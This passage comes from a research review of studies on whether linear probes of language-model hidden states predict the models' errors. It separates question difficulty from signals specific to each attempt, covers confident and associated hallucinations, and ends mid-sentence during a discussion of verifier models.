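The probes predict human difficulty better than the model's own success rate in every case, partly because the human ratings come from large numbers of students, while the success rates of GPT-OSS-20B come from only five attempts per problem. At the high setting, the model also solves most of the problems, so many of them share the same success rate and no probe can rank them against each other. But word counts already predict much of the human rating, and adding the hidden state raises the correlation by 0.09 to 0.15. For the model's success rate, it raises the correlation by 0.15 to 0.17. Beyond what word counts capture, hidden states are therefore at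 least as informative about the model's chances as about human difficulty.

Difficulty for people and difficulty for GPT-OSS-20B also diverge as the model reasons more. The correlation between the success probe's predictions and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 at the low reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the high one. At every setting, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. However, the model wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it solved them reliably.

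These results show that the probe detects something other than human difficulty, but what it detects may not be specific to one model. A probe that detected what is hard for language models in general would also beat human ratings. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test probes on other models' hidden states. Ashuach and colleagues did, and found that in mathematics these probes worked as well as probes on the model's own hidden states. The simplest reading of both studies is that the difficulty Lugoloobi and colleagues found is mostly shared among language models. The two studies used different models and problems, though, so this remains a guess until someone runs both comparisons on the same data.

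Other evidence suggests that much of a problem's difficulty is shared across models. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the success rates of two unrelated models on 500 coding tasks. Bao and colleagues rephrased mathematics problems in several ways and measured how often a model changed its answer. Models changed their answers more on problems that other models failed, with an average correlation of 0.49 even among problems that the model itself had solved. How often a model changes its answer therefore partly reflects how hard the problem is for other models.

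### What routing needs

Routing problems to different models is the main practical use of these probes, and it does not require much model-specific information. Lugoloobi and colleagues' router predicts each model's chance of success, subtracts a penalty for its cost, and picks the model with the highest result:

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i\;\big(\hat{p}_i - \lambda c_i\big)$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the probe's estimate for model $i$, $c_i$ is that model's cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, GPT-OSS-20B at its highest setting solved 92.0% of the problems for $40.00. The router solved 92.1% for $12.56, including the cost of running every model on every question to read its hidden state. Without the router, GPT-OSS-20B at its medium setting solved 91.4% for $11.78, so the router solved about 35 more of the 5,000 problems for another $0.78.

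A router can save money using general difficulty alone, by sending easy problems to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Routing with no cost penalty is a better test of model-specific information. If the probes detected only general difficulty, the router would always choose the strongest model and could not outperform it. On MATH, the router solved 93.1% of problems, slightly more than the best single model. On GSM8K it solved 94.0%, compared with 94.5% for the best single model, and on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 the two were equal. Shi and Assunção found a similar result for coding agents with a router that used the issue text. Choosing a model for each issue gained 0.41 percentage points over always using the best one, with a 95% interval from −1.83 to 2.85.

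How difficult tasks are for one model can be enough to decide where another should spend computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated an agent with a budget of 2 million tokens for 500 coding tasks. When it took the tasks in turn, it solved 53 on average. When it ordered them by a different model's success rate divided by average token use, it solved about 167, close to the 173 it reached with its own success rates. Some of the gain comes from knowing each task's average token use, which the simulation supplied in advance. But the success rates came entirely from the other model, and the method didn't require reading hidden states.

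### Does a success rate count as encoding failure?

The title of Lugoloobi and colleagues' paper, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, treats a predicted success rate as an encoding of failure. There is a good case for this, because a hidden state that indicates a 10% chance of success also indicates that failure is very likely, and a user can act on that before the model uses any computation on an answer. When answers are sampled, no pre-answer probe could show more than the chance of success.

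A low success rate can also reflect a stable cause. A model that fails the same question nine times out of ten probably has a persistent problem with it, such as a missing fact or a phrase it misreads in the same way on most attempts. In the toy case, 90% of failures are of this repeated kind, so a state that encodes the success rate contains information about most of the failures an overseer will see.

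A question's success rate contains very little information about why the model fails on it. A missing fact and a misread phrase can both lead to a success rate of 10%, and they call for different remedies. The success rate is also the usual measure of what a model can do, so a probe that recovers it equally supports the claims that models represent their capabilities and that they represent their failures. Showing that a model's internal state encodes the failure mode would take a further test, such as comparing questions with equal success rates on which the model goes wrong in different ways.

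Detecting general difficulty counts less clearly as predicting a model's failures, because the model may always solve problems that students find hard. For example, the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B at its highest setting predict human difficulty with a correlation of 0.83, yet the model solves 84% of the same problems by majority vote. If an alarm flagged the half that humans find harder, the model would still solve most of the flagged problems.

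## What signal remains when the question is held fixed?

Unlike a pre-answer probe, a probe that reads the hidden state during or after the answer can rank a right attempt above a wrong one at the same question. In the studies that test this directly, probes mostly rank between half and three-quarters of such pairs correctly. That is much weaker than the pooled AUROCs suggest, and the visible text often contains as much information.

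### Comparing attempts at the same question

Even simple measures of certainty lose most of their predictive power when the question is held fixed. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) scores reasoning attempts by how certain the model is of each token. One such score, the logit gap, ranks 80.1% of right–wrong pairs correctly when the two attempts answer different questions, but only 58.3% when they answer the same one. The pooled AUROC is 0.799, almost the same as the figure for different questions.

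Hidden-state probes show a similar drop. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) samples ten answers per question and keeps the questions with both right and wrong answers. Within these questions, a probe's AUROC is well above chance but lower than its overall AUROC on every dataset. Counting how often each answer appears among the ten samples works about as well as the probe.

Some of the drop may come from how researchers train the probes. A probe trained on many questions at once mostly learns to separate easy questions from hard ones, because nearly all the pairs in its training data differ in that way. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the average hidden state of all $n_q$ attempts at question $q$ before fitting the probe:

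$$\tilde{h}_{q,i} = h_{q,i} - \frac{1}{n_q}\sum_{j=1}^{n_q} h_{q,j}$$

This step removes from the training data whatever the attempts at a question have in common, including the question's difficulty. A probe trained without this step may miss information about the attempt that the hidden state contains.

The signal also depends on how far the attempt has gone. For coding agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report a predictor whose within-task AUROC was 0.500 before the run and only 0.50 to 0.57 after five steps. Signals grew stronger later in the runs but were weaker for more capable agents, with a score of 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Results from small models may therefore overstate what a probe could detect in better ones.

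### A strong pooled signal that shrinks within problems

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim about signals during reasoning. Nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters wrote step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a linear probe used the hidden state at the last token of each solution to predict whether it contained an error. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.669 to 0.977. In one example, a model correctly calculated that a herd gives 260 litres of milk a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly total. The model rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe estimated a 93% chance of an error.

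The AUROCs come from cross-validation on only 100 problems. Yuan and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.724 to 0.956 for five of the models on 200 new problems. The smallest model's AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.724.

The highest figure, 0.977, is for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 33% of the problems, while a related 7-billion-parameter model solved 62%. Many of the larger model's outcomes may have depended on something other than mathematical ability, such as the 512-token limit on reasoning or the required answer format. If so, the probe could score well by detecting solutions that break off without an answer.

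Yuan and colleagues also found a signal after the first reasoning step. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.787 there, compared with 0.590 for a classifier based on the words of that step. They infer that the model detects errors that do not show in its text. But the hidden state can contain information about the problem, which was not part of the text classifier's input. Both figures also come from comparisons across different problems, so difficulty could account for the gap.

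To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared the probe's error scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They report Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. The last column gives rough AUROC estimates, calculated as $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, which assumes that the right and wrong solutions' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

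| Model | Pooled AUROC | Problems with right and wrong solutions | $d$ | Approximate AUROC with difficulty controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.956 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.737 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.762 | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.811 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.852 | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The paper's text reports a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for $d$ and describes the differences as significant, but its table includes a value of 0.13. For the DeepSeek model, which had extra training in reasoning, the difference ran in the wrong direction and was not significant. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of mixed problems, but the other rows are based on similar numbers of them. Three of the five models thus show a moderate signal about the attempt. Among these three, the drop from the pooled figure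 is steepest for Qwen2.5-3B, which has the best pooled result.

### Diagnostic, not causal?

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to improve the answers of two Qwen models. All four largely failed, so they call the signal diagnostic rather than causal, meaning it reflects the quality of the computation but does not control it.

Their steering experiment removed part of the hidden state's component along the probe's error direction $\hat{w}$ during generation:

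$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Across five strengths $\alpha$, accuracy ranged from 47% to 56% for the smaller model (baseline 53%) and from 60% to 64% for the larger model (baseline 60%). This fits the paper's conclusion, but the same result would follow if the direction mainly encoded difficulty, since erasing the information that a problem is hard does not make the problem easier.

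They next sampled up to 12 solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions, this method reached 62% accuracy for the smaller model, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For the larger model, it reached 70%, compared with 72% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. Better choices were available, since at least one of the 12 solutions was right on 88% of problems for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. These results are further evidence that the probe is weak at telling right from wrong solutions to the same problem. They do not test causation, because choosing among finished solutions only requires a score that ranks them well.

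In the third test, the model revised its solution when the probe flagged an error, but accuracy did not change. Even when the researchers triggered the revision only on solutions that were actually wrong, accuracy rose by just one percentage point. A perfect error detector would therefore barely have helped, because these models could rarely repair a solution after a warning.

The last test, activation patching, copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Blending the copied states equally with the new attempt's own states reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero. Yuan and colleagues consider this their strongest causal evidence, but the copied states came from a different text, so accuracy may have dropped only because they did not fit the new context. Subtracting the error direction in the same set-up did not cause a similar drop, and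 it raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. However, the published percentages are consistent with a set of 15 problems, in which case the gain is only two more correct answers.

These particular edits did not improve the model's reasoning in the experiments, but the model may still use the signal.

### Before the model states an answer

A probe that reads a finished solution may only be measuring the solution's correctness. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried to rule this out by reading the hidden states before the model had stated any answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times on every token. It had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

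An earlier version of the test cut the text at the line marked as the final answer, but Kirin then found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion above that line. The new test uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes answers that a text filter flags as having already reached a conclusion by that point. Kirin set the filter and the rule for choosing the cut before generating the data.

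On the first set of questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities and 0.641 for a classifier based on word and character patterns. These figures still compare different questions, and prompt length and the number of reasoning steps a question needs were enough to reach 0.686. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, token probabilities and question features together reached 0.681, about the same as the hidden states at 0.683. Combining all three gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain, from −0.006 to 0.109, includes zero.

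For pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the table shows how often the probe scored the right one higher.

| Test | Pairs | Ranked correctly | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, second set, held-out questions | 73 | 74% | 64–83% |
| Logic, second set, all questions | 237 | 71% | 65–77% |
| Logic, first set | 209 | 68% | 60–76% |
| Logic, a related model | 102 | 57% | 46–67% |
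| GSM8K (school word problems) | 253 | 53% | 45–61% |

The logic result for Ouro-RLTT is the clearest evidence so far that a hidden state can contain information about an attempt before the answer appears. Kirin calls the last two tests unresolved because their intervals include both chance-level performance and a useful signal.

On the logic task, the probe may be detecting attempts that are about to conclude too soon. In 78% of the pairs from the second set, the wrong answer reached its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. Concluding too soon is a way of failing, but perhaps one specific to this task.

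The text also contains some of this information. The word-pattern classifier ranked 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly from the same 48 tokens, and DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to predict correctness from the text, ranked 72% correctly. On the first set, DeBERTa also matched the probe across questions, with an AUROC of 0.770, but this result depended on how the attempts were graded. When Kirin graded each attempt by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's rose to 0.777.

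### How the signal grows during generation

If hidden states contain information about the attempt, predictions should improve as the model writes. *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models* (Chiu and Liu, 2026) tested this in two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. These models start with a fully masked answer and fill in its tokens over many steps, 128 in this study, instead of writing from left to right.

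The first state depends only on the prompt, so it gives a baseline for each task.

| Task | AUROC from the prompt | AUROC late in generation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

The gain was about 0.08 to 0.11 on these tasks, but only about 0.04 on a fourth, which required output in JSON, a structured data format. For most tasks, a probe on an ordinary language model's prompt state did about as well as the baseline, so Chiu and Liu attribute the baseline's performance mainly to difficulty.

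The source of the gain is less clear. Each question appears once in the main analysis, so the later states might simply represent its difficulty better. Most of the answer is also visible late in generation, so the probe can assess the answer itself. Chiu and Liu acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of diffusion from that of repeated refinement in general.

They ran one test that holds the question fixed. They started each JSON task from five random seeds, scored the five attempts after one step, and completed only the highest-scoring one. This improved accuracy by 0.0%. But the attempts had hardly begun to differ after one of 128 steps, and JSON was the task with the smallest gain. Choosing among seeds late in a GSM8K solution would better test whether the added signal concerns the attempt rather than the question.

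### A signal after the answer

When a model gives only one answer per question, researchers can measure the question's difficulty separately and adjust for it statistically. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* does this for Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question, then saw its answer and judged it right or wrong, then answered again. A probe read the hidden state at the line break just after the first answer, before the request for a judgement.

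The probe predicted the model's verdicts on its own answers with an AUROC of 0.986. This figure does not measure how well the probe detects errors, because the model approved 68% of its wrong answers.

To test whether the probe merely detects difficult questions, the researchers sampled 20 more answers to each question and recorded the share that were right. They trained a second probe to predict this share, which estimates how reliably the model knows the answer. The two probes' weight vectors were almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.007. The researchers take this as confirmation that the error signal is independent of difficulty.

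Perpendicular weights are weaker evidence than they seem. The covariance of two probes' scores depends on how the hidden states vary as well as on the weights:

$$\operatorname{cov}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h) = w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If two entries of the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second have perpendicular weights but identical scores.

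The nested regression is a better test because it compares predictions instead of directions. The researchers first predicted an outcome from the share of the 20 samples that were right, the model's stated confidence, its verdict and the probability of its answer. They then added the probe's score and checked whether the fit improved.

The AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.958 for predicting whether the model would change its answer, and from 0.915 to 0.934 for predicting whether the second answer would be right. Twice the gain in log-likelihood was about 100 in both cases, whereas with an irrelevant predictor it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The hidden state therefore contains information about the outcome that the four measurements miss. Some of that information could still concern difficulty, because a share estimated from 20 samples has a standard error of up to 0.11, and the hidden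 state could improve on that estimate.

The effect is modest in the case that matters most, the 856 wrong answers that the model later changed. For these, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.524 for stated confidence. The corresponding probe on Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.679.

Another experiment held the question fixed and changed the answer. The researchers showed Gemma wrong answers to 1,929 questions and counted how often it approved them. It approved 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible substitutes, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of unrelated ones. Gemma's evaluation therefore depends on the answer as well as the question, but it is least sensitive to Gemma's own errors.

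This signal also has a causal role. The researchers corrupted the answer's tokens, which almost eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in one middle layer recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing only the line-break state had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer holds the same information. Yuan and colleagues had tested whether an error signal improves the reasoning. This experiment tests whether it influences a later judgement, which it could do without improving the reasoning.

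### Does the probe do the sum itself?

Arithmetic allows a more specific test, because a probe can predict an answer rather than just whether the model will be correct. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, asked Gemma 2 2B to add pairs of three-digit numbers and read the hidden state at the equals sign. They trained one probe to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. If the two predictions differ, the model is probably about to make a mistake.

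A simple linear regression on the digit failed, but a circular probe worked. It projects the hidden state onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle $\theta$, as on a clock face with ten hours:

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h), \qquad \text{digit} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

In the last layers, both kinds of probe were right more than 90% of the time, and most detectors correctly classified over 90% of the model's answers on a set split evenly between right and wrong answers. On additions within word problems, the detectors stayed near chance until about layer 15 and reached 80% to 90% accuracy in the final layers. Detectors trained only on bare additions reached about 85%.

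These tests do not compare two attempts at the same sum, so balancing right and wrong answers does not control for difficulty. A more serious worry is that the second probe, if flexible enough, might learn to add the two numbers itself, since the hidden state contains both. Its disagreement with the model would then not show that the model represents the right answer.

Sun and colleagues reply that such a probe should work as soon as the numbers are available. At layer 5, probes could already identify each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, yet probes for the sum became accurate only in much later layers. So the probe probably doesn't do the whole calculation, though it could still do the last part if later layers put the numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues think the probe more likely refines partial, noisy information about the result than reads a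 clean representation of the right answer.

In Kirin's logic task, a probe was trained to predict which option the model would choose. When the model made a mistake, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. When two attempts at the same question ended in different options, the probe matched an attempt to its own option just 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The early hidden states thus contained information about the right answer but little about the option a particular attempt would reach.

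Sun and colleagues also used their detector to correct errors. It flagged 200 steps in the word problems, 178 of which were wrong, and the model then recomputed all the flagged steps. The best prompts fixed 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all the correct ones unchanged. As in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, finding the errors was easier than getting the model to fix them.

### Two models on the same item

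Comparing different models on the same item is another way to hold difficulty fixed. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, studied six models that locate an object in a picture from a description and write the coordinates of a box around it. For each model, they trained a linear map to predict the box from the hidden state just before the model writes it. The training target was the model's own box, so the method needs no correct answers. The error signal, which they call the residual, measures how little the predicted box $r$ overlaps with the written box $b$:

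$$u = 1 - \frac{\text{area of } r \cap b}{\text{area of } r \cup b}$$

The residual is 0 if the boxes coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. It mainly helps detect boxes drawn around the wrong object. When Cui and colleagues added it to probes trained on 2,000 labelled examples, the AUROC for these errors rose by between 0.026 and 0.049.

Most of this gain comes from the item. Replacing a model's residual with the average residual of the other five models on the same picture improved detection by about the same amount (ratio of gains 1.01, interval 0.77 to 1.30).

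To isolate the signal that remains when the question is held fixed, Cui and colleagues took 559 cases in which one model located the object correctly and another boxed a different object. The residual identified the model that erred in 60.8% of them (interval 54.3% to 67.4%), and in 63.7% of a second set of 406 cases. They describe this analysis as exploratory. A score can also do well in a comparison between models simply by being higher for weaker models, and the predictors that Shi and Assunção tested on coding agents gained much of their apparent skill this way. The result therefore supports a small signal specific to the model, but it cannot show whether the residual would separate a good attempt from a bad one by the same model.

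## Do probes detect wrong answers or answers the model doubts?

Probes mostly detect answers the model doubts. Their AUROC, often around 0.9, falls to between about 0.6 and 0.86 on errors that a model makes confidently. When a model is wrong about whether its answer is correct, a typical correctness probe tends to give the same wrong verdict.

Confident errors are the hardest and most useful test of a probe. An overseer can catch many doubtful answers without a probe by checking the model's output probabilities or asking the question several times. Neither check works on an error that the model gives with high probability and repeats every time.

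A good overall AUROC can hide poor performance on these errors. Because AUROC is an average over pairs of one failure and one success, the figure for all errors is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = s\,A_{\text{confident}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{doubtful}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of errors that the model makes confidently. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on doubtful errors and 0.50, no better than guessing, on confident ones. Its overall AUROC is a seemingly respectable 0.82 when $s$ is 20%, but falls to 0.66 when $s$ is 60%.

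### Errors that follow a learned association

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides factual errors by whether they come from something the model learned about the subject. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model that relies on this link may write that he was born in Chicago, although he was born in Honolulu. The researchers call this an associated hallucination. The same link also produces right answers to other questions about him. If a model has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston and guesses that she was born in Portland, the error is an unassociated hallucination.

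The two kinds of error look alike on the page, so the researchers sorted them with an intervention. They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and it answered 3,506 correctly. They then ran each prompt again while blocking attention to the name. Attention is the mechanism through which a token draws on the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the model had to continue the sentence without using what it had computed about the person. The researchers compared the next-token probabilities before blocking, $P$, with those after, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

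$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing and grows as the two distributions differ more. An error counted as associated if its divergence exceeded the average for right answers. By this rule, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were not.

The researchers trained a separate detector for each kind of error, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 right answers, and tested it on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

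| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the last token of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The results for a Mistral model are similar, with last-token AUROCs of 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated errors. Poor transfer cannot explain the low figures for associated errors, because those probes were trained on errors of the same kind. For unassociated errors, page views alone reach an AUROC of 0.87 without any access to the model, so the probes' high scores may largely reflect how obscure the person is.

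Cheang and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new prompts that led to such errors. It refused prompts that led to associated errors about as often as those it had previously answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When they trained it on associated errors instead, its refusal rate for new prompts of that kind rose to only 33%.

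Part of this result comes from the sorting method. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that associated errors had to depend on attention to the name, because the researchers selected them for it. The selection probably also favours confident errors, because blocking the name tends to change the output most when the model had concentrated its probability on one answer. If so, the sorting partly explains the near-chance result for answer probability.

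Cheang and colleagues therefore compared the groups on measurements that played no part in the sorting:

- **Corrupted hidden states.** Corrupting the hidden states of the name or of the last token changed the output strongly for both right answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors.
- **Size of the name's hidden state.** Its length was almost the same for associated errors as for right answers. For unassociated errors it was about 5% shorter in the middle layers.
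- **Popularity.** Among the least-viewed people, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 14% and 34%.
- **Clustering.** The silhouette coefficient is near 1 when two groups form separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.40 for unassociated errors against right answers, and 0.002 for associated errors.
- **Repeated sampling.** A score based on agreement among five samples detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.84 and associated ones with 0.62.

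These checks make it unlikely that the two groups differ only in how they respond to blocked attention. But they all use the same sorted groups, so a different way of sorting might give a smaller contrast. The last-token probe's AUROC of 0.69 shows that the groups' hidden states differ somewhat, despite the clustering result. Two groups can overlap heavily in most dimensions and still differ along one direction.

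### Creating the association in training

A more direct way to test the effect of associations is to put them into the training data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city, a university and an employer. They trained small GPT-2-style models on texts about 10,000 of them. Each surname had an assigned value for an attribute, and a setting $\rho$ controlled how often people with that surname actually had it. With probability $\rho$ a person received the assigned value, and otherwise a random one of the $k$ possible values. The chance that the surname gives the right answer is therefore

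$$P(\text{surname is right}) = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

At $\rho = 0$ the surname is useless, so the model has to memorise each person. At $\rho = 0.9$ it can answer most questions from the surname alone.

The researchers asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and 2,000 new people, whom they created by changing middle names, and tested whether detectors could tell the two groups of answers apart. As $\rho$ rose, linear probes got worse, and so did scores based on output probabilities and attention. The same happened when the researchers added the invented people to the training of SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model. Refusal training also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

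This experiment shows that the association causes the loss of detection, because nothing else about the data changed. However, the detectors lose the ability to recognise unfamiliar people. The new people have no true birthplace, so every answer about them counts as a hallucination. A model that answers from the surname can do so without looking up the individual, so its hidden state may contain little information about whether that person appeared in its training data. That would explain why the probes fail, and it fits the finding that associated errors and right answers come from similar processing.

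Wang and colleagues also prove a related result for kernel regression, a simplified type of model. Suppose labels are +1 or −1, and in some region a surface feature predicts the label 99% of the time. The best prediction in that region is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$, or −0.98 where the feature points the other way. The researchers show that a model that fits its training data exactly and still generalises well will approach these values on new cases in the region. Any confidence threshold below 0.98 therefore accepts the model's confident guesses. The proof concerns output confidence, so it does not show that a probe on hidden states must fail.

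Nobody can set $\rho$ for existing models, so the researchers used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly a question and an answer are associated. They divided the number of articles that mention both the entities in the question and those in the model's answer by the number that mention either. In one case, a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.0785 for the wrong answer and 0.0099 for the right one.

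On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, detection worsened steadily as this overlap increased. On the 20% of questions with the strongest associations, most detectors for GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, including linear probes, did little better than guessing. This comparison is fairer in one respect than the one by Cheang and colleagues, because it groups right and wrong answers by the same measure of association. But the overlap measures association only approximately, and strongly associated questions may differ from the rest in other ways.

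A model can make an associated error even when it has the right fact. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) studies cases where the model can access the relevant knowledge but a prominent association in the prompt repeatedly overrides it.

### Errors that the model repeats

Confidence can also be measured from a model's behaviour, without claiming anything about the cause of an error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question the model got wrong. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The share $s$ of confident errors therefore grows as models improve, and a probe that scores well on a small model may score worse on a larger one.

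The researchers built test sets with equal numbers of each kind of error and tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Their probe was a small neural network that read the hidden state at the last token of the answer. The table shows the range of AUROCs across models and datasets. Semantic entropy, one of the methods tested, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the groups.

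| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Self-judgement | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. These errors barely vary between samples, so a score that measures variation cannot rank them above correct answers. Its AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary more.

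The probes do worse on self-consistent errors too, but they stay well above chance. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model's hidden states alone do not provide enough signal to detect these errors. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) makes the stronger claim that methods based on the geometry of hidden states fail fundamentally on them. An AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 does not fit that claim, at least for trained probes. However, part of that AUROC may come from the test design. Tan and colleagues selected the errors for consistency but apparently did not do the same for the right answers, so a trained probe could score slightly higher by treating high consistency as a sign of error.

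*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) measures how much of the contrast between repeated and varying errors comes from defining the groups by agreement. The researchers sampled three answers per question and called an error repeated if at least two answers agreed and varying if all three differed. A score based on disagreement had an AUROC 0.35 to 0.46 higher on varying errors, but they treat this gap as largely circular because disagreement also defines the groups. For the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, they then used only information from a single run, such as when the model settled on each answer token and how confident it was just before. The gap shrank to between 0.04 and 0.16 and was statistically significant in four of six tests, while the AUROC on repeated errors rose to between 0.60 and 0.79. Repeated errors are therefore harder to detect, but by less than tests based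 on agreement suggest.

Whether an error is repeated also depends on the model. Repeated errors made up 16% to 30% of Dream's errors and 59% to 77% of the other three models' errors. On 181 of the 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied. The reverse happened on only 17.

### Confident errors against confident right answers

The cleanest comparison is between right and wrong answers that the model repeats equally often. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) makes this comparison with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, which had to find the relevant numbers in a company's financial report and calculate a result. Wang called an answer confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger of the two benchmarks, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong.

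On the confident FinQA answers, a linear probe on the average hidden state of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77. The best of the scores based on the model's output, which included the model's judgement of its own answer, reached only 0.55 to 0.63. The probe therefore detected some errors where the output showed no sign of doubt. Its advantage was largest when the model used the right numbers but the wrong operation, and when the answer had the wrong sign.

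Several checks weaken these figures as evidence of the model's knowledge of its own errors. In a pilot that included both confident and unsure answers, the same probe reached an AUROC of 0.625 on a copy of one model with random weights. Even an untrained network's hidden states reflect surface features of the text, so 0.63 is a better baseline than 0.5. A probe applied before the model answered recovered most of the advantage, and reading the answer as well added at most 0.04. The probe therefore seems mainly to recognise kinds of question that the model reliably gets wrong. Training a probe on one of the two benchmarks and testing it on the other lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, enough to remove its advantage.

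Even so, the signal could help reviewers check financial answers of a familiar kind. If they checked the 20% of Qwen3-8B's FinQA answers that the probe ranked most doubtful, they would find 45% of all errors, compared with 37% if they chose the answers using the model's self-judgement.

### Why another model's hidden states help

Tan and colleagues improved detection by showing the question and the answer to a second model, the verifier. They trained a second probe on the verifier's hidden states and combined the two scores:

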